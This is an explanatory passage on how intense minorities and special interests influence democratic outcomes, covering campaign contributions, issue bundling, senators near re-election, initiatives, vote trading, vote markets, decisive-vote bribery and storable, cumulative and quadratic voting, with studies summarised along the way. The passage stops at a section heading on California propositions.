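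Suppose a policy costs the average informed voter L dollars. Let f be the share of informed voters a party loses for each dollar of L, and h the share of uninformed voters it gains for each dollar of campaign spending. The party loses (1 − α) · f · L of the total vote by adopting the policy, and a contribution of C wins back α · h · C. The smallest contribution that makes up for the loss is therefore

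C = [(1 − α)f / (αh)] · L.

For the clean-air rule, L is $10. Suppose that a loss of $100 per person drives away 1% of informed voters and that $10 million of campaign spending attracts 1% of uninformed voters.

| Uninformed share of voters | Contribution each party needs to oppose the rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1 million |
| 10% | $9 million |
| 2.4% | About $40 million |
| 1% | $99 million |

The ten companies would save $80 million. If each party has an even chance of putting its policy into effect, the companies would pay each party up to $40 million. They can therefore stop the rule as long as at least about 2.4% of voters are uninformed. As the uninformed share approaches zero, the price rises without limit, because the money has hardly any voters left to sway. When every voter is informed, Grossman and Helpman find that interest groups are "ineffectual" and both parties choose the policy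 with the greatest total benefit.

When a policy can vary by degrees, the companies would buy a weaker rule. With one organised group, each party acts as if it were maximising

φ · (the group's welfare) + [(1 − α)f / (αh)] · (the average informed voter's welfare),

where φ is the probability that the party's policy takes effect. The party with the better prospects has a higher φ, so it makes larger concessions and receives more money. Concessions are also larger when informed voters differ widely on ideology, since fewer of them will switch parties over a clean-air rule.

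Competition among groups can undo this bias. If every voter belonged to exactly one organised group, and informed voters were representative of the rest, the parties would again choose what was best for voters collectively, no matter how many were uninformed. In *Demosclerosis, or special interests “R” us*, Lohmann observes that almost every citizen belongs to some special interest, yet describes modern democracies as trapped in a collective dilemma. The two views differ over what groups lobby about. In Grossman and Helpman's model, groups defend their members' interests on every policy, whereas a teachers' union whose members all drink milk is unlikely to campaign against a milk price support.

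### Would anyone expose the favour?

In Grossman and Helpman's model, uninformed voters respond to campaign spending without asking who paid for it. Wittman's *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989) argued that earlier work had greatly exaggerated such information problems, and that democratic markets work as well as economic ones. He expanded the article into a 1995 book. According to a hostile review, Mises Daily's *Civic Religion Revisited*, the book argues that politicians can profit by informing voters, that party labels, reputations and endorsements substitute for detailed knowledge, and that voters discount claims from biased sources.

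A challenger who reads the pricing bill once can explain it to every drinker in a ten-second advertisement. According to the adambrown.info notes on a 1986 article by Denzau and Munger, challengers and the media have reason to publicise an incumbent's wayward behaviour, so even rationally ignorant voters get some representation.

Wittman also relies on the law of large numbers. If voters' mistakes are independent, a large majority can win a direct vote with very little knowledge. Its members have to be right about 56% of the time to outvote a fully informed minority of 10%, and only about 50.5% of the time to outvote a fully informed minority of 1%. Ignorance also doesn't always favour special interests, since uninformed people may exaggerate how much wasteful projects cost them.

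But mistakes don't cancel out if the same advertisement misleads everyone. The *Mises Daily* review, from an institute that advocates private property and a smaller state, objects that Wittman never says what democracy is efficient compared with, offers little evidence, and underestimates how rational it is for a single voter to stay only superficially informed. Rival parties may also have reason not to criticize each other. In Grossman and Helpman's model, the companies pay both parties, so neither can attack the other for a concession it also made.

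The press can report only so much at once. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) examines 666 votes in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents' preferred position if they had received more money from interest groups that opposed it. This link was significantly stronger when events such as natural disasters drew attention away from politics.

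Donors may give to politicians who already agree with them, but that alone wouldn't explain why the link strengthens when the news is focused on other events. The finding supports Wittman's premise that publicity restrains politicians, but also shows that the restraint is uneven. It doesn't establish special-interest domination, because we can't tell from a constituency's preferred position how much people on each side had at stake.

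Even a milk drinker who hears about the price support has to decide whether $10 matters more than taxes, schools and the other issues on which the candidates differ.

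## How does one vote on many issues help single-issue groups?

Candidates take positions on many issues, but each voter has only one vote. Political economists call this bundling. A milk drinker who dislikes a candidate's position on milk prices may still vote for that candidate because of their positions on taxes and schools. A dairy farmer who chooses between candidates on milk prices alone is a single-issue voter.

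Suppose all 900 drinkers and all 100 farmers vote, and everyone knows about the price support. The two candidates disagree about taxes, which split the drinkers 450 to 450, and the farmers vote on milk prices alone. If only one candidate backs the price support, that candidate wins by 550 to 450, so the other does best to back it too. The farmers then have no reason to prefer either candidate, and taxes decide the election. The price support survives whoever wins, even though it would lose a referendum by 900 to 100.

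### When siding with the few loses votes

The drinkers can stop this if just 100 of them start voting on milk prices alone, because those 100 cancel out the farmers. Siding with the farmers gains votes only while fewer than about 11% of drinkers vote this way, the same threshold as for turnout and information. A sudden jump in the price of milk might be enough to make that many drinkers switch.

An opposing group of single-issue voters has the same effect. If 100 bakers care only about cheap milk, a candidate gains as many votes by pleasing them as by pleasing the farmers, so the candidate might as well follow their own opinion.

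A group can also be too small to matter. A candidate who leads 525 to 375 among the drinkers can oppose the price support, lose every farmer and still win 525 to 475. The farmers have the most influence when the contest on other issues is close. Even then, a candidate who strongly dislikes the price support may accept some risk of defeat rather than back it.

This argument assumes that $10 never changes a drinker's vote, but it might if the drinker is almost undecided between the candidates on taxes. If people respond to each issue in proportion to their stakes, backing the price support loses a candidate more votes among the drinkers than it gains among farmers with $50 each at stake, so bundling alone doesn't lead to domination. Domination becomes likely when people ignore small stakes, perhaps because they consider only the two or three issues that matter most to them.

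### A coalition of minorities

Downs pointed out that a party can sometimes win by siding with the minority on one issue after another, a strategy he called a coalition of minorities. This works only if more than half of voters are in the minority on some issue and care more about it than about the issues on which they agree with the majority.

Suppose six policies each benefit a different 100 of 1,000 voters by $60 and cost everyone else $10. Each policy helps 100 people and hurts 900, and its losses of $9,000 exceed its gains of $6,000, so it fails both a head count and the total-stakes test. One party opposes all six policies and the other backs all six. Each member of the six groups gains $60 from one policy and loses $50 from the other five, so 600 people come out $10 ahead and vote for the second party. The remaining 400 lose $60 each. The second party wins, although everyone knows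 what the policies do and weighs all their gains and losses. Legislators can reach the same result by trading votes.

If voters count small losses, a rival can break up the coalition by backing only five of the six policies. That leaves 900 people $10 better off than the full package would, so the rival wins by 900 to 100. Another party could then drop a second policy, and so on until none is left, at which point the full package would win again. Downs thought this favoured the opposition, because the government has to commit first.

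But if nobody changes their vote over $10, the rival who drops the sixth policy loses the 100 people who benefit from it and gains nobody. The coalition then lasts because people overlook small losses.

### Senators near re-election

The US Senate offers a way to test whether politicians respond to single-issue voters. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so on any given vote some senators face reelection within two years while others have much longer. If voters remember recent decisions better than old ones, a senator has most reason to please single-issue voters near the end of a term.

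Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, examined votes on gun control, the environment and reproductive rights. When Gallup asked people in 2017 to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 3% named the environment, fewer than 2% named gun control and fewer than 0.5% named abortion. The balance of single-issue voters differs across these issues. Gun-rights supporters are much stronger than their opponents, and environmentalists face no similarly single-minded group. Abortion has intense minorities of similar size on both sides.

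In Bouton and colleagues' model, senators care about both policy and re-election. A senator who disagrees with the stronger minority may vote by conviction early in the term and side with that minority near its end. A senator who already agrees with the minority has no reason to change. The researchers used party as a stand-in for conviction, so they expected Democrats to move towards gun rights and Republicans to move towards environmental regulation. They expected no movement on abortion.

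They compared senators in the last two years of their terms with other senators, and compared the same senators at different times. They made the second comparison in case gun bills tend to come up when particular senators are close to re-election.

| Issue | Expected change near re-election | Compared with other senators | Compared with the same senators at other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | Democrats vote for gun rights more often | 7.0 to 8.5 percentage points | About 10 points |
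| Environment | Republicans vote for regulation more often | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Reproductive rights | None in either party | No significant change | No significant change |

Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, cast 11 votes on guns in the period studied. His only vote for gun rights came in 2008, and it was also the only one of the 11 that he cast in the last two years of a term.

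The estimates for guns are based on 1,460 individual votes between 1994 and 2012, and they are imprecise. The comparison across senators is consistent with anything from almost no change to about 14 points. The environmental estimates use more than 37,000 votes since 1971, so they can detect much smaller changes. The abortion result fits the theory, but it is harder to interpret because the data could not reliably rule out a change as small as the one on the environment.

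Further tests examined senators with less reason to fear the voters. Democrats seeking re-election became 8 to 12 points more likely to vote for gun rights near the end of their terms, while those retiring showed no clear change. Republicans showed the same contrast on the environment. Safe senators, defined as those whose last winning margins were in the top 10%, also showed no significant change, although there were few of them. In the simplest comparison, safe Republicans and other Republicans differed little on the environment, moving by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively.

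The size of the minority mattered too. Bouton and colleagues measured it by subscriptions to gun magazines and membership of environmental organisations in each state. Democrats moved towards gun rights only where subscriptions were neither very low nor very high. One would expect this if senators ignore a very small group and side with a very large one throughout their terms. Republicans showed a similar pattern on the environment.

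These changes would seldom decide a bill. In a party with 50 senators, about 17 are in the last two years of their terms. A change of 7 to 10 points among them would shift one or two votes on a gun bill, and a change of 2 points would shift about one vote on every third environmental bill. But the method detects only influence that varies over the term, so a Democrat who represents a state with many gun owners and always votes for gun rights adds nothing to the estimate.

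The results also don't show domination, because nobody measured how much each side had at stake. On the environment, green single-issue voters may even have pushed Republicans towards what most people wanted. In a 2017 Gallup poll that Bouton and colleagues cite, only 35% of people said economic growth should take priority over environmental protection.

Money is another possible explanation. Bouton and colleagues doubt it, because lobbying spending on gun regulation was only about 2% of that on finance and insurance. But a small sum may have a large effect on an issue that few other donors care about, and senators also need money most when an election is near.

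Evidence from state legislatures suggests that re-election matters less in general. In *Direct Democracy and Political Economy*, the economist Matsusaka compared 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws with the results of later referendums on the same laws. Legislators sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time, and their own ideology explained most of their votes. Those in competitive seats were not reliably more likely to vote with the majority. This is compatible with the Senate results, because a legislator who fears losing may pay more attention to a single-issue minority than to the majority.

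### The 2013 background-check vote

In December 2012, a gunman killed twenty children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, the Senate considered an amendment to expand background checks on gun buyers. About nine in ten Americans supported such checks, but the amendment failed. President Obama said it failed because its opponents, though outnumbered, stayed focused on this one issue at election time.

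A simpler explanation is that the amendment needed 60 votes to advance under Senate rules, and the vote was 54 to 46 in favour. But the rule doesn't explain why 46 senators opposed something so popular.

In Gallup's *Senate Defeats Background Check Measure, Which 91% of Public Supports. Why?*, Frank Newport considers several reasons for the defeat. Each state has two senators regardless of population, so the 23 smallest states have 46 senators but only about 13% of the country's people. Yet the vote did not closely follow state size, and with national support at 91%, most people in every state probably supported background checks. Senators also have to win their party's nomination, and primary voters may differ from the rest of the state. A group that can mobilise its members has an advantage in primaries, as Obama suggested.

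People may also have supported background checks without supporting gun control in general. Only 58% of Americans wanted stricter gun laws. The Senate voted on an assault weapons ban the same day, and the political scientist Brian Schaffner found that senators' votes on it closely matched support for stricter gun laws in their states. If senators treated the background-check amendment as a vote on gun control in general, they were less out of step with the public than the 91% figure suggests.

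It is also unclear which side should have won on the total-stakes test. If the other 9% of the public all opposed background checks, they would have needed to care just over ten times as much per person to outweigh the supporters. Some gun owners may have cared that much, but so may people who feared being shot. The vote shows a majority failing to get its way, but it is not clear evidence of domination.

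### Showing candidates how much one cares

Candidates can respond to intense voters only if they can identify them, and anyone can claim to care deeply. Hill (2022) argues in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* that people prove they care by doing things that would not be worthwhile if they cared less. They might donate, volunteer for a campaign or sit through public meetings.

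His model has three voters and two candidates who want their votes. Two of the voters prefer one policy, and the third prefers another. Each voter has a stake of either 1 or some larger amount, such as 6. The candidates know which policy each voter prefers but not how large each voter's stake is. Before the candidates choose their policies, voters can take political action, which takes time, effort or money.

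A voter is more likely to support a candidate whose policy is worth more to them. Both candidates therefore side with the minority voter if they believe this voter has at least as much at stake as the other two combined. This is the total-stakes test applied to what candidates believe the stakes are.

Suppose each voter has a one in four chance of having a stake of 6 and otherwise has a stake of 1. In one equilibrium, everyone with a stake of 6 takes an action that lowers their own payoff by 0.5625, and nobody with a stake of 1 does. A minority voter who acts wins if neither of the other two voters acts. The chance that both of them have a stake of 1 is 0.75², which is also 0.5625. A minority voter with a stake of 6 can therefore expect to gain about 3.4 from winning, well above the 0.5625 lost by acting. One with a stake of 1 can expect to gain only 0.5625, which equals the loss, so bluffing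 would leave them no better off.

The majority is worse off when people can communicate in this way, but society as a whole may be better off. Each time the minority voter changes the policy, that voter gains 6 and the others lose 1 each, for a net gain of 4. But intense voters on both sides also incur losses by taking actions that often change nothing. These losses average 3 for every change of policy, so society comes out 1 ahead. Hill proves that society benefits only if the larger stake exceeds 5, the point at which the net gain equals these losses.

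The candidates can also misjudge the majority's stakes. In another equilibrium, only the minority voter ever takes action, at a cost of at least 1. Suppose the chance of a stake of 6 is now one in five, so the average stake is 2. When the minority voter acts, the candidates compare that voter's stake of 6 with the majority's expected total of 4 and choose the minority's policy. But there is a 36% chance that at least one majority voter also has a stake of 6. Domination then occurs, because the majority loses despite having at least 7 at stake in total.

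Larger groups also have to overcome free riding. Hill avoids this problem by assuming that candidates treat a group as indifferent if even one member fails to act. Real candidates could hardly apply that rule to a group of 900 people, let alone millions. A small organised group is probably better at showing that its members care, even when a larger group has more at stake in total.

Wealth can mislead candidates too. A $1,000 donation from a billionaire is much weaker evidence of strong feeling than the same donation from someone living paycheck to paycheck. Hill's results hold only if candidates allow for this difference.

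### Voting on one issue at a time

If bundling protects the price support, a separate vote on milk prices should remove that protection. According to Matsusaka (2025), citizens in 26 American states can collect signatures to put a law to a public vote. An initiative proposes a new law, and a veto referendum challenges one that the legislature has passed.

*Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) analyses how direct votes on single issues change the influence of an intense minority. In its model, two parties disagree about public spending. Most voters support a regulation, but a minority cares more about stopping it than about spending. A party that chose a candidate in favour of the regulation would lose some of its own supporters to the other party. If most members of each party care more about controlling spending than about the regulation, both parties will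 choose candidates who oppose the regulation.

The majority then has no chance of getting the regulation, whichever party wins. Besley and Coate prove in the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens’ Initiatives* that allowing initiatives gives the majority some chance. An interest group can reduce this chance by spending on the campaign, but the regulation may still pass.

The proof assumes that putting an initiative on the ballot costs so little that some ordinary citizen will find it worthwhile. In practice, Bouton and colleagues point out, organisers usually hire firms to run opinion polls and collect signatures. Free riding would make it hard for the drinkers to raise the money. An organised group can afford it more easily, so single-issue groups may have more say over which questions reach the ballot. Their members may also turn out at higher rates, and the wording of a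 measure can influence the result.

Voters again face the information problem. Matsusaka imagines a "Forest Preservation Initiative" that might protect forests or secretly let timber companies cut down more trees. He argues that voters don't have to read it, because they can see whether the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, or the timber industry supports it. This works only if both sides can make their views known, so he suggests limited public funding when one side has no money to campaign.

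### Who wins initiatives?

Businesses spend heavily on ballot measures. Corporations provided $2.0 billion of the $4.2 billion that campaigns spent on ballot measures in California between 2000 and 2020, and unions provided $647 million. In 2020, companies such as Uber and DoorDash spent $205 million on an initiative that let them keep treating their drivers as independent contractors. The initiative passed, and unions had raised $19 million to oppose it.

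Victories like this seem to be unusual. In a study of California for the Public Policy Institute of California, the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that citizen groups passed 60% of the initiatives they supported, while economic interest groups passed only 22%. Measures failed at about the same rate whether citizen groups (59%) or economic interest groups (58%) opposed them. Newswise (1999) summarises Gerber's conclusion that wealthy groups have successfully used direct legislation to pressure politicians and block other people's proposals, but citizen groups have been much more effective at passing new laws.

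The 22% figure comes from only 31 ballot measures between 1988 and 1990, as PPIC reports. It also doesn't show that money is useless. Supporters may spend most when they expect to lose, which would make spending look ineffective even if it helped. *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, 2011) used a statistical method designed to correct for this on California ballot measures from 1976 to 2004. It found that spending in favour of an initiative substantially raised its chance of passing, while spending against it had the opposite effect.

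A longer record also suggests that business does poorly. Matsusaka (2023), in *Is Direct Democracy Good or Bad for Corporations and Unions?*, examined state initiatives from 1904 to 2021 and found that more of them would have harmed business than helped it. Shares of companies that had contributed to the campaign tended to do better than expected when voters rejected an initiative and worse than expected when they passed one. Unions fared similarly.

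Samantha Eyler-Driscoll reports figures in ProMarket from an earlier version of this research, which focused on energy, finance and tobacco. Only 19% of the initiatives would have benefited the industry concerned, and only 2% both benefited it and passed. But this part of the study covered just 178 initiatives, because it excluded those that had unclear effects or divided an industry.

The California spending figures also suggest that companies get a better deal from legislators. Between 2000 and 2016, 57% of corporate contributions to ballot measure campaigns went to the opposing side. When the legislature had proposed the measure, 98% went to the supporting side. Legislators may have avoided proposals that would hurt large companies. But they may also have proposed different kinds of laws, such as borrowing for construction projects, so we can't tell from this contrast how much influence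 business had.

Voting on issues separately seems to bring policy closer to majority opinion. Matsusaka compared ten prominent issues across the 50 states and found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time. A match was 18% to 19% more likely where direct democracy was available. But states that allow initiatives may differ in other ways. Eyler-Driscoll points out that states where business was already weak may have been more likely to adopt them.

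The threat of an initiative can change policy, because legislators may amend a law to keep one off the ballot. Matsusaka (2012) estimates that this threat matters, but that initiatives that pass have an effect several times larger. When voters reject an initiative, legislatures tend to move policy in the opposite direction to the one it proposed, so a failed attempt to abolish the price support might leave the farmers with a larger one.

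Legislators have often tried to make initiatives harder to use. In *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955–2024*, Matsusaka (2025) counted an average of 2.2 proposed amendments restricting direct democracy per two-year election cycle, four times as many as would have expanded it. He found little evidence that legislators proposed the restrictions to prevent particular policies or to retaliate for past defeats, so the proposals are weak evidence that special interests were protecting themselves.

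With full turnout, an initiative counts every vote equally, however strongly the voter feels, so it also takes influence away from minorities that deserve to win. A farmer who cares only about milk prices gets one vote on them and one on every other measure, and can't use the other votes to add weight to the first. Elected representatives can take into account how strongly people feel, which Hill considers a possible advantage. Some voters may do so themselves, since Matsusaka estimates that 74% of voters on California ballot measures between 1986 and 2020 gave significant weight to the common good. But the evidence on how minorities fare under direct democracy is limited and mixed, and most of it concerns race, language and sexual orientation rather than economic interests.

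## What happens when votes can be traded, bought or saved?

A farmer who cares only about milk prices would give up a vote on school funding for a second vote on milk. Legislators routinely make swaps like this, and economists have studied what would happen if people could also sell their votes or save them for the questions they care about most. Trading, selling and saving votes all give intense minorities more power, including those that fail the total-stakes test.

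### Farmers and their roads

Tullock's *Problems of Majority Voting* (1959) studies vote trading, or logrolling, using the example of a township of farmers. A later version appears in Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. A hundred farmers vote on repairs to local roads. Each road serves only four or five farmers, but all of them share the cost through a property tax.

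Suppose a township has 20 roads with five farmers on each. Repairing a road costs $1,000, or $10 for each of the 100 farmers, and is worth $150 to each of the five who use it. The total benefit is $750, which is less than the cost, and the repair would lose 95 to 5 in a separate vote.

Suppose the farmers on 11 of the roads agree to vote for one another's repairs. They have 55 votes, so all 11 repairs pass. Each of these farmers pays $110 in tax and gets a repair worth $150 to them. The other 45 farmers pay $110 each and get nothing. The coalition gains $2,200 and everyone else loses $4,950. The coalition would still gain if each repair were worth only a little over $550 in total to the farmers on that road, because the other farmers pay 45% of the bill.

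Each repair is a case of domination because, after tax, the five farmers on the road gain a total of $700, while the other 95 lose a total of $950.

Buchanan and Tullock didn't expect such a coalition to last. The farmers on the nine excluded roads could win over the farmers on two of the 11 included roads by promising them even better maintenance, and the new majority would be just as easy to break up. They expected overlapping bargains instead, in which each farmer trades with just enough others to get one road repaired. If all 20 roads get repaired this way, each farmer pays $200 for a repair worth $150, and everyone is $50 worse off than if the township had repaired nothing. But the farmers on any one road can't avoid a loss by refusing to trade, because they would still pay $190 each for the other 19 roads.

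The same trades are beneficial when the repairs are worth more. If each repair is worth $300 to each farmer on the road, it brings $1,500 in benefits and costs $1,000, but it still loses a separate vote by 95 to 5. With trading, all 20 repairs can pass, and each farmer pays $200 for something worth $300.

Buchanan and Tullock saw a reasonably strong ethical case for some vote trading. They imagined a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. It might win a national referendum because most voters mildly favoured it, but they argued that it would never pass Congress because the minority's supporters would offer their votes on other bills to stop it.

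They also pointed out that trading changes a result only if the minority feels more strongly than the majority. But the minority does feel more strongly in both versions of the road repair example. The five farmers on a road each have $140 or $290 at stake after tax, depending on the version, against $10 for everyone else, and trading can get the repair passed either way.

### Trades that leave everyone worse off

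A vote trade between two people also affects everyone else who cares about the result. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reviews an influential example from William Riker and Steven Brams (1973). Three voters decide on six proposals, each of which gives one voter a gain of 3, another a gain of 2, and the third a loss of 4. Each voter opposes two of the six. If nobody trades, all six pass by two votes to one, and each voter has a net gain of 2.

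Any two of the voters can agree that each will help defeat a proposal the other opposes. Each gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4, while the third voter misses out on two gains of 3. Once every pair has made such a trade, all six proposals have failed and everyone has 0. All three voters are then worse off than when they started, even though each trade benefited the two who made it.

Each defeat is another case of domination, because one voter with 4 at stake has beaten two voters with a combined 5 at stake. If each proposal's opponent stood to lose 6 instead, the same trades would raise everyone's total from −2 to 0.

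If all three voters could bargain together, they would agree to pass everything. Casella and Macé report a proof that when groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome, and no other outcome would be better for everyone. But other sequences can go on forever. Overall, they judge vote trading to be typically inefficient.

Whoever writes the bills can cause a similar loss without any vote trading. In an example that Casella and Macé take from Câmara and Eguia, each of three voters gains 3 from one project and loses 2 from each of the other two. Every project fails on its own. A single bill containing all three also fails, because each voter would lose 1 overall. But the bill writer can cut each project in half and write three bills, each containing halves of two different projects. Each bill passes because two of the three voters gain 0.5 from it. All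 three projects then go ahead in full, and each voter ends up 1 worse off.

### A market for votes

People could use money to trade votes without finding someone who wants the opposite swap. But votes are unusual goods, because the value of one vote depends on who holds the others.

Suppose two people would gain $12 and $10 from a proposal, and a third would lose $30. The opponent needs to buy only one vote to defeat it. At a price of $11, the supporter with $10 at stake would sell. But the other supporter's vote then becomes worthless, so that person wants to sell too. Above $12 both want to sell, and below $10 neither does. No price makes the number of votes for sale equal the number wanted.

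*Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) avoids this problem by letting people choose at random between buying and selling, at a price where supply and demand match on average. It finds an equilibrium in which only the person with the most at stake on each side ever tries to buy votes. Each of these two tries to buy enough votes to control a majority alone, and everyone else offers to sell.

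The majority loses its advantage because its own members sell their votes. Someone with a small stake would rather have the money than a vote that is unlikely to matter, so the majority member who cares most has to buy allies' votes before the other side does. In a large electorate, a buyer on each side almost always places an order, but only one of them can get a majority. The market fills one order at random, so each side's chance of winning approaches one half, whether the minority makes up 40% of the electorate or 10%.

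Suppose 901 people prefer A and 100 prefer B, with stakes spread evenly from zero to $100 on both sides. A buyer needs 500 votes besides their own for a majority. If the highest stake on each side is about $100, a vote sells for about 20 cents, and the winning buyer spends nearly $100 to control the decision. Under majority rule, A always wins, and its supporters have about $45,000 at stake in total. In the market, B wins about half the time, although its supporters have only about $5,000 at stake. On average, the winning side therefore has 44% less at stake than under majority rule.

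The minority also wins too often in small groups. When one person in nine is in the minority and stakes are spread evenly, that person wins at least about a third of the time. By the total-stakes test, they should win at most a ninth of the time.

This is a limit case with demanding assumptions: nobody is short of money, people know whether they are in the majority, and the market fills each order completely or not at all. If the market can fill part of an order, the equilibrium almost never exists in a very large electorate. Another equilibrium, in which nobody trades, always exists.

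The highest stakes on the two sides also have to be fairly similar, with neither more than about twice the other in a large electorate. The equilibrium doesn't exist if every farmer has $50 at stake and every milk drinker has $10, but it could exist if a few cheesemakers on the drinkers' side also had $50 at stake. If the minority's average stake is much higher than the majority's, a vote market might do better than majority rule.

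Laboratory results support the theory. Casella and Turban describe an experiment in which a majority of three and a minority of two could trade votes for money. In every session, the minority won more often than it should have, and participants did worse overall than they would have without trading. Casella and Macé report that the same experiment had better results when the two groups' leaders bargained over the votes. The minority then won too rarely, but the outcome was still better than under majority rule. A leader considers the whole group's stake, whereas someone who sells a single vote ignores the harm to their allies.

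### Paying only for a decisive vote

Outsiders can buy votes too, and it may cost them almost nothing. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that a buyer can capture a committee by promising a large reward only to members whose votes turn out to be decisive.

Dal Bó's 2004 draft gives the example of three neighbours who own a green space that a developer wants to buy cheaply and fill with houses. The sale needs two of their three votes and would cost each neighbour $10,000. The developer offers each neighbour one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive. The table shows what one neighbour gains or loses.

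| How the other two vote | Vote no | Vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | 1 cent |
| One yes, one no | $0 | 1 cent, after the $10,000 loss and the $10,000 reward |
| Both yes | −$10,000 | −$10,000, plus 1 cent |

Voting yes is one cent better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. The sale passes three to none, so no single vote was decisive and the developer owes three cents. The neighbours lose $30,000 between them, even if the developer gains only $1,000. A single owner would have refused any offer below $10,000.

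Talking beforehand doesn't help the neighbours unless they can make binding agreements, because each would still do better by voting yes. The scheme works for a committee of any size and any voting rule except unanimity. If the sale needs all three votes, every yes vote is decisive, so the developer has to pay for all of them.

The scheme also depends on the developer seeing how everyone voted. With secret votes, the developer can only promise to pay if the sale goes through, and then has to compensate two of the neighbours almost in full, at about $20,000. The developer also has to pay about $20,000 if the votes are visible but the only offer allowed is a simple one for each yes vote.

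But secrecy in a legislature also stops constituents from punishing members for their votes. Suppose the three voters are legislators who would each lose $4,000 worth of re-election prospects if constituents saw them vote yes, whatever the result. Buying the vote then costs at least about $12,000, because the buyer has to make up for this loss even when no single vote is decisive. Dal Bó concludes that secret voting suits general elections, while public voting may be better for legislatures.

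Competition between buyers also raises the price. If any rival can enter for free, a buyer has to pay something to capture the decision, but if entry costs even a little money, a single buyer may still get it for almost nothing.

Dal Bó suggests that this could help explain why some groups seem to get favours worth far more than they spend on politics. That would be hard to confirm from payment records, because the largest promises never have to be paid. A buyer may not need such complicated promises. In the model in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), the cheapest strategy is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority of the committee. Each member accepts because the proposal seems certain to pass regardless. Larger committees are cheaper to capture in this model, while requiring a larger majority makes capture more expensive if members differ enough.

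### Saving votes for one question

People can also show how strongly they feel about a decision without trading votes. With storable votes, everyone gets the same total number of votes for a series of decisions and chooses where to use them.

Suppose 900 milk drinkers and 100 farmers vote on ten questions, including a milk price support, and each person has ten votes to divide among them. If the drinkers cast one vote on each question and the farmers put all ten on milk, the farmers win on milk by 1,000 to 900 and have no say on anything else. The way people divide their votes shows only which questions matter most to them, so the farmers win whether they have $120 or $50 each at stake, even though winning with $50 at stake is domination.

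Casella and Macé report that in a large electorate, people generally do best by putting all their votes on the question they care about most. The farmers would then win unless at least about 11% of the drinkers also care most about milk.

A milder version of the rule gives everyone one regular vote on each question and one bonus vote to use on any one of them. If the bonus counts as much as a regular vote, the farmers can cast at most 200 votes on milk against 900. A minority then needs more than a third of the electorate to win, even if all its members use their bonus votes on the same question and nobody in the majority does. In theory, this version improves on majority rule in a large electorate, however much the bonus vote counts. But the proof assumes that stakes follow the same pattern on both sides and on every question, so it doesn't cover a contest like the one between farmers and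 drinkers.

Cumulative voting applies a similar idea to elections with several seats. Each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can give them all to one candidate. If ten seats are open, the farmers can give one candidate 1,000 votes. The drinkers have 9,000 votes, or 900 for each of ten candidates, so they can't keep the farmers from winning a seat. With eight seats, the farmers' candidate would get only 800 votes, and the drinkers could win every seat by giving 900 votes to each of eight candidates. One seat in ten gives the farmers a representative who can trade votes, though it isn't enough on its own to pass a price support.

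Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, report that Illinois used cumulative voting for its state house from 1870 to 1980. Dozens of local governments use it today, often because a court ordered it after a voting rights lawsuit. They cite research in which places with cumulative voting had 5% higher minority turnout than similar places without it. But places that had such lawsuits may already have had a more politically active minority.

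To avoid this problem, they ran laboratory elections in which voting was costly. They fixed in advance how many candidates a party would support, so participants decided only whether to vote. The treatments varied the number of seats and the size of the minority. In every treatment, as predicted, cumulative voting raised both the minority's share of the seats and its turnout relative to the majority's. A seat was worth the same to everyone, however, so the experiment shows how the rule helps a small group, not how it helps a group with more intense preferences.

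### Paying the square of one's votes

Quadratic voting is meant to make influence proportional to stakes by raising the price of each extra vote. Casting n votes on a question costs n² credits, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. Posner and Weyl propose a version in which people pay with money, which the organisers then return to the voters in equal shares.

Suppose a credit costs one cent and each additional vote raises a side's chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. A drinker with $10 at stake values each additional vote at 2 cents and buys one, because a second would add 3 cents to the bill. A farmer with $50 at stake values each additional vote at 10 cents and buys five, because the fifth adds 9 cents and the sixth would add 11. A farmer with $120 at stake buys 12.

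| Stake of each farmer | Votes for 100 farmers | Votes for 900 drinkers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 500 | 900 | Drinkers |
| $120 | 1,200 | 900 | Farmers |

Both results pass the total-stakes test. In general, the last of n votes costs about 2n credits, so a person with stake v buys votes until

2n = v · (the increase in the chance of winning from one more vote).

If everyone agrees on the size of that increase, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to their stake.

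By contrast, if every vote cost a flat one cent, a farmer who valued each additional vote at 10 cents would keep buying and could control the decision alone. The table compares the total price of 901 votes, enough to beat the drinkers' 900.

| Who buys the 901 votes | One cent per vote | Quadratic price |
|---|---|---|
| One farmer | $9.01 | $8,118.01 |
| 100 farmers in equal shares | $9.01 | $81.18 |
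| 901 people with one vote each | $9.01 | $9.01 |

Quadratic pricing therefore makes it very expensive for a few people to outvote many, but cheap for a larger group to do so. Casella and Macé describe a laboratory test by Goeree and Zhang in which this kind of vote buying led to better results than majority rule. After trying both, 90% of the groups chose to keep vote buying. However, people with moderate stakes bought too many votes, and people with extreme stakes bought too few.

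Buying votes with money gives richer people more influence. Organisers can avoid this by giving everyone an equal budget of credits to spend across several questions. But the credits a person spends on a question then measure how much it matters to them compared with their other concerns.

Suppose everyone has 100 credits. A farmer who cares only about milk spends them all on it and gets ten votes. A drinker with $10 at stake on milk and $100 at stake on taxes buys votes in that proportion, so about one credit goes to milk and buys about one vote. The farmers then win by 1,000 votes to about 900. They would win even if each had only $50 at stake, so giving everyone the same budget can let a single-issue group dominate.

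### Four California propositions

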